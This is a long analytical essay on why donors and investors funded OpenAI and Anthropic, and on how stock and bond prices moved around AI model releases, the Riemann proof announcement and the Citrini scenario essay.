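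Fear of AI led Musk to fund OpenAI, but he kept funding it only while he thought the lab could win and that he would have a say in it. In August 2017, while he was negotiating for majority ownership and initial control of a for-profit OpenAI, the manager of his family office held back the usual quarterly $5 million, and Musk told him to keep holding it. According to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*, from the technology site The Verge, Musk testified that he later donated over $10 million more after the others assured him that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. He was as afraid as ever after he left. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at zero and said that humanity's future was unfortunately in Hassabis's hands.

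### OpenAI's other donors

The remaining $90 million came from donors whose reasons are harder to establish. Altman testified that OpenAI set out to raise $100 million in 2018 and raised slightly under $50 million. The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* lists the main donors for that year, including the foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman; Gabe Newell, who runs the video game company Valve; Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz; and Alameda Research, the trading firm of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Some of the money came through Fidelity Charitable, which passes on gifts for clients and so hides who gave them. Amazon's cloud business was also on the list, presumably because it wanted OpenAI as a customer.

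Good Ventures is the most likely of these backers to have given money because of AI danger, since it funds causes that effective altruists recommend. In one exhibit, from September 2017, Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis passed on to him what Altman had told her about Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist. Karnofsky was annoyed by the plan to turn OpenAI into a business and had "potentially offered" a larger sum if it remained a non-profit. This is hearsay, and Altman had a reason to tell this story, since he told Zilis he was happy to keep the non-profit. If it is true, donors worried about AI risk were willing to give more for a structure they thought safer.

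Some of OpenAI's early donors may have been drawn by its openness rather than by arguments about danger. When Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, learned in March 2018 that OpenAI planned a commercial arm, he wondered in an email whether the big donors knew. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded "an open effort" so that it could build something closed and profitable. He didn't mention danger, but he was not a donor himself and was guessing at their motives. GeekWire reports that he discussed the email when he testified in 2026, because Musk's lawyers relied on it heavily. For Musk, openness and safety were much the same motive, since he saw wide distribution as the protection against a single ruler. Openness may have been the whole attraction for Hoffman or Newell.

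OpenAI also received computing that is not counted among its donations. According to a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, Amazon supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million. Microsoft then won the account by offering what Altman called a $50 million "compute donation" over three years, which at face value is more than Musk gave in total. Microsoft's staff wanted a famous customer, a "halo effect" for the company's new cloud service and a reputation for leading in AI.

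### Anthropic's first two rounds

After leaving OpenAI, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a group of colleagues raised $124 million for Anthropic in May 2021. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) names Tallinn as the lead investor. Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested, as did James McClave of the software company Infotech and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Neither McClave nor Schmidt was known mainly for warning about AI.

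Anthropic raised $580 million in a second round in April 2022. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reports that Bankman-Fried led the round and that Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. The other named investors included two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. About $500 million of the round came from Bankman-Fried's businesses. He was then the most prominent donor to effective altruist causes, which included AI research.

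No trial has made these investors' emails public, so their motives have to be inferred from what else they funded. The evidence that concern about AI danger motivated Tallinn is strong, because he had spent years funding and promoting work on the subject. The evidence is weaker for Bankman-Fried, because he bought shares that could rise in value. A jury also found in 2023 that he had stolen his customers' deposits on a vast scale, so some of the money in Anthropic's largest early investment may have come from people who didn't know they were funding an AI lab.

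These investors acted on evidence of capability as well as an argument about risk. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first round, it listed its team's earlier work, beginning with GPT-3 and including research on how language models improve with scale, and promised systems that would be "steerable, interpretable, and robust". An investor worried about AI had a reason to want such a lab to exist, and GPT-3 was a reason to believe that this team could build one. Tallinn and Moskovitz could have given the money to people who only wrote about the danger, as both had done before, but they invested in people who had already helped to make one of the most capable systems in the world.

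### Why Microsoft changed its mind

Microsoft put far more money into OpenAI than all the donors combined, and its executives argued about the investment in writing. They were unimpressed for several years. In June 2017 Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers so that OpenAI could train a system to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. In August Altman promised "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Jason Zander, a cloud executive at Microsoft, accepted that publicity from Altman and Musk would help but refused to "take a complete bath" on the price. Microsoft turned the project down, and OpenAI took it to Google.

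By early 2018, Microsoft executives thought less of OpenAI. Scott complained that it treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used for AI. Harry Shum, who ran AI research, had visited the lab a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. Eric Horvitz, the chief scientist, suspected that the Dota project came from "a need to show how AI can crush humans" and served Musk's wish to make people worry about AI's power. If he was right, the Dota match was a capability demonstration intended partly as a risk argument, but it did not persuade Microsoft as either.

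In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Scott had made the case a month earlier in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates, which later became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), he admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" while the labs competed at what he called game-playing stunts, and that this had been a mistake. Language software changed his mind. Google had built BERT, a model that represents the meaning of text and so helps a search engine match questions to answers. Its larger version had 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Microsoft's engineers had Google's published design but still needed about six months to train a copy, because their infrastructure was inadequate. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when they began, so it had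 a year to put the model into products and start on larger models.

Scott wrote in an email that one measure of how well Google Search answered questions had jumped by ten percentage points, and that Gmail's sentence completion was "getting scarily good". He concluded that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning, and said this had made him "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal.

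Scott had a motive to exaggerate the gap because he was arguing for a large expense, but his readers could check the six-month figure with their own engineers. Most of the email is redacted in the public copy, and he may have had other reasons. When the email was released, Quartz took it as a sign that the partnership grew out of fear of Google's dominance, and the other documents support that reading. Hood expected the real profit to come from selling cloud computing. She also noted that the cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI had designed to protect its mission, was higher than the value of most public companies, which made it neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". The public announcement included a promise to keep safety at the centre, but nobody in the published parts of the internal discussion gives AI danger as a reason to invest.

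Microsoft therefore fits the view that demonstrations attract investment, though not the famous demonstrations. Scott was persuaded by a published language model that his own staff had struggled to copy, not by a year of spectacular game-playing. The public hardly notices results of that sort, and a chart of investment marked with AlphaGo and ChatGPT would leave them out.

### Investors often see results first

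Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) puts Microsoft's total investment through early 2023 at about $13 billion. Most of it was the $10 billion that Microsoft committed in January 2023. The documents show that this deal was well under way before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the release did not start it, even though Microsoft made the commitment eight weeks afterward.

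Microsoft had already agreed in March 2021 to invest up to another $2 billion, which it didn't disclose for nearly two years. The two companies began negotiating the next round in the summer of 2022, while OpenAI was still building ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) recounts that The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported "advanced talks" on 20 October. According to Fortune (2023), documents sent to prospective investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing a deal. OpenAI's staff had meanwhile been working towards a revenue target. Mira Murati, then one of its vice presidents, testified that Altman told her they needed to reach $100 million in revenue for Microsoft's investments to continue.

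Nadella's worry also predated ChatGPT. In an April 2022 email, he wrote that Microsoft risked becoming the next IBM, which built the personal computer but let a small supplier, Microsoft, own the valuable software inside it. The email is good evidence about why Microsoft invested its later $10 billion in OpenAI. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* uses it to explain the whole $13 billion, but Microsoft had committed up to $3 billion before he wrote it.

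ChatGPT cannot have prompted the talks, but it could have affected the price or final size of Microsoft's investment. The memo to Microsoft's board that set out a $92 billion return dates from January 2023, when the chatbot's success was already clear.

Microsoft could see more of OpenAI's work than the public could. It supplied the computers, and by October 2020, as Altman told Musk in a text message, it had its own copy of GPT-3 to use in its products. Ordinary customers could only send requests to the model through OpenAI. A backer with this access can react to a result months before anyone outside hears of it. The investment still depends on capability, but the relevant date is when the backer saw the result privately. Private access can also discourage an investor, as Shum's visit did.

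### How much of the money was risk-motivated

The labs' funding can be divided up roughly, as long as every choice is stated. The calculation below covers OpenAI and Anthropic but not DeepMind, which raised its early money privately and has been funded by Google since 2014.

The total for the end of 2018 is $128 million, made up of $38 million from Musk and the $90 million that OpenAI says other donors gave. It includes some donations that arrived after 2018.

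By the end of 2022 the total had grown to $4.0 billion. Microsoft had promised OpenAI up to $3 billion, and the total includes the full amount. GeekWire reports that Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85% of the money from OpenAI's limited partners, the investors in its new for-profit company, so the others had put in about $176 million. Anthropic's two rounds added $704 million.

The calculation for the end of 2025 adds only Microsoft's $10 billion and OpenAI's $40 billion round of March 2025, bringing the total to $54 billion. The true total was higher because OpenAI raised other money and Anthropic raised several large rounds after 2022. The 2025 percentages are therefore upper limits, unless much of the missing money was also risk-motivated.

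The numerator depends on which funders' motives one accepts. The strict count includes Musk's gifts and Anthropic's two rounds, excluding the $500 million from Bankman-Fried's businesses. The middle count includes that $500 million. The broad count also includes every other donation to OpenAI, on the grounds that the donors were giving to a charity whose aim was safe AGI.

| Risk-motivated share of outside funding | End of 2018 | End of 2022 | End of 2025 |
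|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count | 30% | 6% | at most 0.4% |
| Middle count | 30% | 19% | at most 1.4% |
| Broad count | 100% | 21% | at most 1.5% |

None of these counts is right. Even the strict one includes Schmidt and McClave, because the investors' separate amounts are not public, and the broad one includes Amazon. Leaving out the cloud companies' discounts also overstates the donors' share. If Microsoft's $50 million of free computing counts as funding, the strict share for 2018 drops from 30% to 21%.

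The middle figure for 2022 is especially doubtful. It would fall from 19% to about 5% if the cut-off were a month later, because the count would then include Microsoft's $10 billion deal. Most of the difference between the strict and middle counts also depends on one man's state of mind, which is a weak basis for a finding.

The fall after 2022 does not depend on such choices. To restore the middle share to 19% in 2025, backers worried about AI would have had to provide more than another $9 billion, over ten times their previous total. Altman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI had raised "approximately $175 billion", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Anthropic's first two rounds and all the early donations to OpenAI together total less than 0.5% of that.

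### Small sums that came first

Measuring early funding by its share of the total understates its importance, because a lab depends more on its first dollars than on later ones. When Musk suspended his donations in 2017, OpenAI was in what Altman called "a very tough position", with very little cash left. Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. At that point $5 million a quarter could determine whether researchers stayed, while in 2025 $5 million would have been about 1/8,000 of a single funding round.

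The early donations also helped pay for the research that attracted Microsoft. Nadella testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI because its research into large language models, the GPT series, looked more promising than other approaches. OpenAI had published the first GPT model in June 2018 and GPT-2 in February 2019, both before Microsoft invested its $1 billion. Donors who feared AGI had therefore helped attract an investor that, as far as the documents show, did not invest out of fear. This is an example of the indirect effect, though it began with donations rather than writing.

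Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had a one-in-ten chance of closing without its $128 million of donations. In expectation, the donations then accounted for $1.3 billion of Microsoft's $13 billion, about ten times what the donors gave. But if OpenAI had closed, Microsoft would have spent some of that money elsewhere. According to Nadella's testimony, Gates wanted the company to build its own AI in 2019 and leave OpenAI alone. If Microsoft would have spent four-fifths of the money on its own lab, the donations added an expected $260 million to AGI investment, about twice their size. The figure would be lower still if someone else had been ready to pay OpenAI's salaries.

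The case that concern about AI risk was needed to raise money is weaker for Anthropic. Its founders had worked on GPT-3, and Schmidt's investment in the first round suggests that they could attract investors who weren't worried about AI. Risk-minded backers may have given them a faster start and more freedom over how to run the company. OpenAI had no such record in 2015, when Musk's fear of DeepMind probably made the most difference.

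## Stock and bond prices around AI model releases

Private emails explain a handful of decisions by Musk, Microsoft and a few others, while market prices combine the judgements of many thousands of investors. Prices can also change within minutes of news, so they may show a reaction that yearly investment totals hide. Several economists have used them to measure how investors respond to a new AI model, usually through an event study, which compares prices in a short window around an event with the prices expected without it.

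### How an event study works

The researcher chooses an event and a window, such as the day of a release and the two trading days after it. She then takes an earlier period, often about a year, and estimates how the company's shares normally move with the market. Whatever the market can't explain is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *M*)

*R* is the percentage change in the share price and *M* is the change in the whole market on the same day. *β* is how far the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and *α* is its average change on a day when the market is flat.

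Take an invented chip maker with a *β* of 1.5 and an *α* of zero, whose biggest customer releases a new model.

| Day | Share price | Market | Expected change | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +4.0% | +1.0% | +1.5% | +2.5% |
| One day later | −0.5% | −1.0% | −1.5% | +1.0% |
| Two days later | +1.0% | +1.0% | +1.5% | −0.5% |

The share price fell on the day after the release, but by less than expected, so its abnormal return was positive. The abnormal returns over the three days totaled 3%.

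The significance of a 3% gain depends on how much the share price normally varies. If the share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% on an ordinary day, the standard deviation over three days is 2% × √3, or about 3.5%, and a gain of 3% could easily be chance. But if the researcher averages 25 separate releases, the standard deviation of the average falls to 3.5% ÷ √25, or 0.7%, and an average gain of 3% would be hard to attribute to chance. Event studies therefore need many events, but there have not been many important AI releases.

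Price changes around a release also reflect only what investors didn't already expect. Suppose a successful release would add $10 billion to a company's value and investors think success is 80% likely. The price will already include $8 billion of the gain, so a success adds only $2 billion, while a failure takes away $8 billion. An impressive model that everyone expected might hardly move the price, even if it is the reason investors hold the shares.

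### Who gained after ChatGPT

Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang studied share prices after ChatGPT's release in a 2023 paper. They used an AI model to judge which work tasks the technology could affect, combined those judgments into a score for each occupation, and then scored each firm by the occupations of its workforce. Their main result, as reported by Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, was that shares in the most exposed firms outperformed shares in the least exposed firms by about 5%.

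An exposed firm in this study is one whose employees do work that a language model might help with or take over. Eisfeldt and her colleagues found that the effect of exposure was separate from the effect of selling AI products, and was stronger for firms that owned a lot of data. OpenAI had no listed shares, but the result suggests that investors expected ChatGPT to make certain other businesses more profitable, perhaps because they could do the same work with fewer people.

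ChatGPT's release suits an event study better than most because few people outside OpenAI expected it. But it is only one event, so although the researchers could compare many firms, the 5% would also include the effect of anything else that favoured office-based businesses in the same weeks.

The result does show that investors noticed ChatGPT well before the investment totals rose in 2024.

### Releases at the frontier

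Borri and colleagues looked at many releases and defined exposure differently. They counted a firm as highly exposed if its share price tends to rise when AI use grows faster. They measured weekly growth in AI use from the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process), dollars spent and active users on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 language models. OpenRouter handled 380 trillion tokens between January 2024 and April 2026.

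Around releases by the leading labs, shares in high-exposure firms beat those in low-exposure firms by 1.7% over five days, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance. The gap fell to 0.9% after Borri and colleagues adjusted for five common patterns in share returns, such as the different behaviour of large and small companies, and for the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. The smaller gap is significant only at the 10% level, which means that chance would produce a result this strong about one time in ten if releases had no effect. Releases from other developers brought smaller responses, as one would expect if investors cared about how capable a model was.

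Nearly half of the apparent effect therefore comes from the kinds of shares involved rather than from AI, and the evidence for the rest is borderline. The study's measure of exposure also doesn't identify the companies that build AGI. It is most positive in retail and most negative in health and non-durable goods.

Most of the gain did not depend on release weeks either. High-exposure firms beat low-exposure firms by about 0.60% a week over the whole period, and by 0.34% when the frontier release weeks are excluded. Borri and colleagues conclude that an important part of the gain is not directly tied to surprising AI news. Investors may learn more about a model's value from months of using it, or from customers' bills, than from its launch. If so, a short window misses much of what they learn from a demonstration. The sample is also biased, because OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the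 world's AI use and attracts many software developers.

### Bond yields fell when theory said they should rise

Government bonds offer a way to ask whether investors expect AGI at all. A bond's yield is the yearly return that a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid, and it falls when the bond's price rises. In the simplest version of the theory,

real interest rate ≈ *ρ* + *p* + *γ* × *g*

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, and *γ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. *p* is the yearly chance of an outcome so extreme that savings no longer matter, because humanity is either dead or living in limitless abundance. People who expect to be much richer in ten years, or dead, have less reason to save now, and borrowers must offer them more. Belief in imminent AGI should raise long-term rates whether investors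 are hopeful or terrified.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested this prediction in 2025 and found the opposite, which *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) calls a puzzle. Long-term US yields fell around major releases, and the falls in 2023 and 2024 totaled 1.5 percentage points, against an average yield of about 4.25%. Using a model of how investors price bonds, Andrews and Farboodi calculated that this would mean either that investors had lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of "bliss" or "doom" by 3 percentage points in total, or that they had lowered their expectations of consumption growth by 0.6 to 3 points. Yet forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their expected dates for AGI earlier around the same releases.

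Nearly all the models in that study were closed, meaning that their makers don't release the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Björkegren added open models, which anyone can download and modify. His sample has 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and the summer of 2025. He tracked long-term yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Yields fell by about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. When he pooled the two groups, the effect was roughly zero.

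He needed a long window because news leaks. One prediction market on the week of GPT-5's release, for instance, began to move on 3 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. But the long window creates another problem. Each one covers 31 trading days, so 47 of them cover 1,457 days, and the whole period had only about 700. An average trading day therefore falls inside two windows at once. Björkegren deals with the overlap by estimating all the effects together:

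change in yield on day *t* = *μ* + sum of *α*ₛ over nearby releases + *ε*

*μ* is the normal daily trend and *ε* is everything else that moved yields that day. A day that comes three days after one release and ten days before another gets the effect for "three days after" plus the effect for "ten days before". This works only if the effects add up and the labs' release dates are unrelated to other news that moves yields.

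Björkegren found that the change in yields around a release did not differ meaningfully with the model's performance, its distance from the best model available, or whether forecasts of AGI moved closer. If yields were responding to what the models could do, better models should have moved them more. The clearest difference was between open and closed models. He suggests that investors may expect the two kinds to spread their gains differently, or that open models may lead more firms to borrow for AI projects, but he also says release dates may coincide with other market movements. Under any of these explanations, the results give little support to the idea that demonstrations persuaded investors at large that AGI was near.

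### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The best-known market reaction to an AI model was the fall in stock prices that followed DeepSeek's release of R1. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific problems, but customers paid $2.19 for a million tokens of its output, compared with $60 for the preview version of o1. DeepSeek also reported spending less than $6 million on the computing to train the underlying model, though outside analysts doubted that its costs were so low.

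*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares this episode with the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI. K3 was also close to the best American models, but Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half OpenAI's price for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
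|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese lab) | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese lab) | – | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies bore the losses. Taboga's explanation is that R1 was news about cost. If a lab could build a leading model so cheaply, the world might need fewer chips, which was bad for Nvidia and possibly good for a large buyer of chips such as Meta. K3 added another supplier of near-frontier models but offered no comparable saving. The new competition mattered most to labs that already sold similar models and had no other large business. Zhipu had made the highest-scoring open model until K3 came out.

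Taboga doesn't claim to have shown causation. His figures are plain price changes, not abnormal returns, and companies were reporting earnings in both windows. In July 2026 investors were also marking down chip shares in general, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. He chose the windows from market commentary about when prices had moved, which makes a large movement much easier to find. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four days before his window for it opens. A five-day window centred on the release date would have ended before the fall began.

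Still, Nvidia's 17% fall is hard to attribute to the general market. If its shares normally moved twice as much as the Nasdaq 100, the index would account for about 6 percentage points of the fall, leaving 11 unexplained. Even this overstates the market's effect, because Nvidia is one of the largest companies in the index and its own fall pulled the index down.

The fall in share prices in January 2025 was misleading about even the direction of R1's effect on AGI investment. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, and the technology giants' capex kept growing at about the same pace. Taboga attributes this to cheaper AI leading people to use far more of it. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from about half a trillion tokens when R1 came out to 58 trillion in July 2026.

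### A proof that didn't lift Anthropic's shares

On Friday 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, since 1859. Anthropic's shares fell, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important*, an Economist column that Hindustan Times republished in December. The column gives this as an example of how far apart Silicon Valley and Wall Street have grown.

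The proof is an unusually pure capability demonstration, and it has held up. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proved the right statement and that several independent checkers had accepted it. Nobody yet fully understands the argument, and IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the problem. Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this result in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

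The shares fell, but the proof probably had little to do with it. Anthropic had gone public only the day before, at an offer price of $83. The table's prices come from *Anthropic Aktienanalyse* (2026), on the German investment site aktiencheck.de, and MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the daily changes reported in finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

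| November 2026 | Anthropic's closing price | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 19 (first day of trading) | $97.17 | +17% on the offer price |
| Friday 20 (proof announced) | $88.91 | −8.5% |
| Monday 23 (first trading after the check) | about $87.70 | −1.4% |
| Tuesday 24 | about $81.90 | −6.6% |
| Friday 27 | $91.88 | +11.0% |
| Monday 30 | about $106.50 | +15.9% |

Technology shares fell broadly on Friday the 20th. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.3%, and Nvidia lost 14% after reports that US regulators were examining its accounts. CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026) mentions investors' worries about a slowdown in data-centre construction and tighter limits on chip exports. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) was already reporting Anthropic's fall at about eight in the morning in New York,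 before the exchange opened. Unless Alpöge posted his proof before then, the shares were falling before anyone could react to it.

An event study cannot settle the question, because it requires a record of how a share normally moves with the market, and Anthropic's shares had traded for one day. Their abnormal return on the Friday would be about −3% if their *β* (sensitivity to market movements) were 1, but close to zero if it were 1.6, which is plausible for a young technology company.

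Monday's fall is stronger evidence that investors were unimpressed. They had had a weekend to read that the proof was correct, and Anthropic's shares fell while the Nasdaq 100 was up 6% or 7% during the day. But investors also had other reasons to sell. Market commentators pointed to the company's high valuation, the large number of new shares and the prospect of insiders selling theirs later. By the 30th, the day Amodei announced his delay, the price was almost 10% higher than before the proof. The measured effect is therefore negative over two trading days but positive over a week and a half.

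Bond prices that Friday show how easily a study of this kind could go wrong. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026), the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by as much as 14 basis points during the day as frightened investors moved their money into safer assets. That is more than the effect Björkegren estimated for a typical closed release over six weeks. A researcher who added the Riemann proof to the list would find another fall in yields around a closed model's success, but a stock-market rout would have caused it.

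Release dates are seldom accidental, because companies plan them with publicity in mind, so an analysis can't safely treat them as random. Alpöge announced his result in the week of his employer's share sale, and on the same day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a new solution to another famous problem, on the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. Labs also respond to each other's releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3, so any long window for measuring price changes around one release includes the other.

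### From share prices to money for AGI

A change in a share price shows that investors have changed their minds about who will profit and roughly how much, but not that anyone has put new money into AI. When one fund sells Nvidia shares to another, Nvidia receives none of the money. For most of the boom, the companies that matter most to AGI weren't publicly traded, so researchers had to look at firms that might use AI, supply it or own a stake in a lab.

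Prices do affect investment when a company sells new shares, and Anthropic's flotation is a large example. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*, reports that the company had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share but charged $83 because demand was so strong. On the 980 million shares in the original offer, that raised almost $9 billion more than the middle of the planned range would have. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Shares Fall 8.77 Percent A Day After Nasdaq Stock Debut* puts the total raised, including a private sale to Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and others, at about $119.5 billion before fees. That is nearly 30 times the previous section's total for outside money for OpenAI and Anthropic up to the end of 2022.

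The proof came too late to affect the offer price, and Friday's fall didn't change the $83 that every buyer had agreed to pay. Their enthusiasm must have come from something they already knew. Anthropic's revenue had grown from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which would be reason enough for many investors. Others may have been impressed by Claude itself, or have believed Amodei's predictions of how powerful its successors would be.

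## Two widely read essays and investors' money

It is hard to tell whether investors believe a prediction unless someone publishes it on a known date and investors act soon afterwards. Two essays nearly meet these conditions. In February 2026 a research firm published a story about an economy wrecked by AI, and shares in companies named in the story fell the next day. In June 2024 a former OpenAI researcher published a forecast of AGI, then started a hedge fund that held about $40 billion at its peak.

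### A story set in 2028

Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on Sunday 22 February 2026. Citrini wrote it with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In the story, AI agents become good enough to do most office work and companies lay off staff. Profits and share prices rise at first. Then the people who lost their jobs stop spending, unemployment reaches 10.2%, the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak and the $13 trillion US mortgage market comes under threat.

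OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the preface, which calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" and denies that it is "AI doomer fan-fiction". The piece is a risk argument, but very different from Yudkowsky's. Its catastrophe is an economic depression rather than human extinction, and it happens because AI works as well as its makers hope.

On Monday the Dow Jones index lost 822 points, or 1.7%, and the S&P 500 lost 1%. American Express fell 7.2%, the delivery company DoorDash 6.6% and the private equity firm KKR 8.9%. The local news site KQ2 noted that the essay had named all three. Two days later Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

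Investors also had other reasons to sell, and Financial Express' *IBM plummets 13% in biggest one-day drop since 2000* lists two. The Supreme Court had struck down most of President Trump's tariffs on the Friday, and on the Saturday he announced a new worldwide tariff of 15%. Anthropic had said that its Claude Code tool could do most of the work of modernising software written in COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. IBM earns a lot from such systems, and its shares fell 13%.

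Tariffs explain the pattern of losses poorly. A credit card company and a private equity firm import very little, yet their shares fell much further than the market. Adam Crisafulli, who heads the research firm Vital Knowledge, told clients that day that tariffs weren't really driving prices and that the main cause was worry about AI's effect on software and other industries. WCBI's *Dow closes down more than 800 points* quotes him and connects this worry with Citrini, but Crisafulli described a worry about AI in general. Business Standard's *Wall Street Slumps on Tariff Uncertainty* (2026) gave tariffs as the main cause.

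Investors were already nervous before Citrini published its essay. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, more than it did after the essay, as investors sold companies they thought AI would hurt (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). The essay may therefore have extended an existing worry to more companies. On the Tuesday the S&P 500 regained 0.8%.

The best evidence for the essay's influence is that the reasons people gave for selling resembled its plot. Traders told Financial Express that the essay was one reason software and financial shares fell. *Stock Market Update*, a running commentary from Briefing.com, attributed the fall in American Express and Capital One to fears that AI would slow spending by people with high incomes. That is a fairly unusual reason to sell credit card shares, and it is close to Citrini's story.

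### An event study with everything in one window

In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) measured abnormal returns that week. He was studying Anthropic's announcements, and his references don't include Citrini's essay. His sample had eight firms that maintain or modernise old software, such as IBM and Accenture, and sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that use it. His benchmark was seven large software and cloud companies instead of the whole market.

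Gong centred his main window on Tuesday 24 February. He did not treat the 23rd as a separate event because the two windows would overlap and he would count the same news twice. But the main window begins on Monday the 23rd, so it also includes the first trading day after the essay and the new tariff. He also reports results for a shorter window, and subtracting these from the main results gives Monday's share.

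| Average abnormal return | 23–25 February | 24–25 February | 23 February (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software service firms | −6.4% | −0.9% | −5.5% |
| Banks, insurers and payment firms | −2.6% | +0.3% | −2.9% |

Nearly all of the fall happened on the Monday. IBM can account for only part of it, because even if its whole 13% loss were abnormal, the other seven service firms would have lost more than 4% on average.

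The financial firms are more useful for separating the causes. Gong reasoned that cheaper modernisation could help companies with old systems by lowering their future costs, but the financial firms' shares fell anyway. He also counted how often each firm's official filings mentioned COBOL and related subjects, and found that this didn't reliably predict how far its shares fell. The COBOL news therefore explains IBM's fall well but is a poor explanation for the fall in American Express, one of the financial firms. Citrini's essay fits American Express better, though data from 31 firms on a single day with several pieces of news can't show how much of the fall it caused. Its effect is even harder to measure because the software shares used as a benchmark were also falling on fears about AI.

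Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports the firm's view that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals. Even if the firm was right and the essay was a bad forecast, it could still have moved prices. For a firm of this size to answer a blog post suggests that its clients were asking about it.

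### Where the sellers went

An investor who sells American Express because they expect AI to ruin its customers might buy shares in the companies building the AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) formally models this idea. In the model, households fear that AI will take their income. They would like to own assets that gain from the change, but ordinary investors can't buy into the most important private companies. They buy listed AI shares as partial insurance, which raises the price of those shares relative to others. Fear of AI would therefore directly raise the valuations of AI companies, even if the buyers wish nobody would build it. A cautious household in the model may prefer to block AI development even when a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, because it cannot insure against the bad one.

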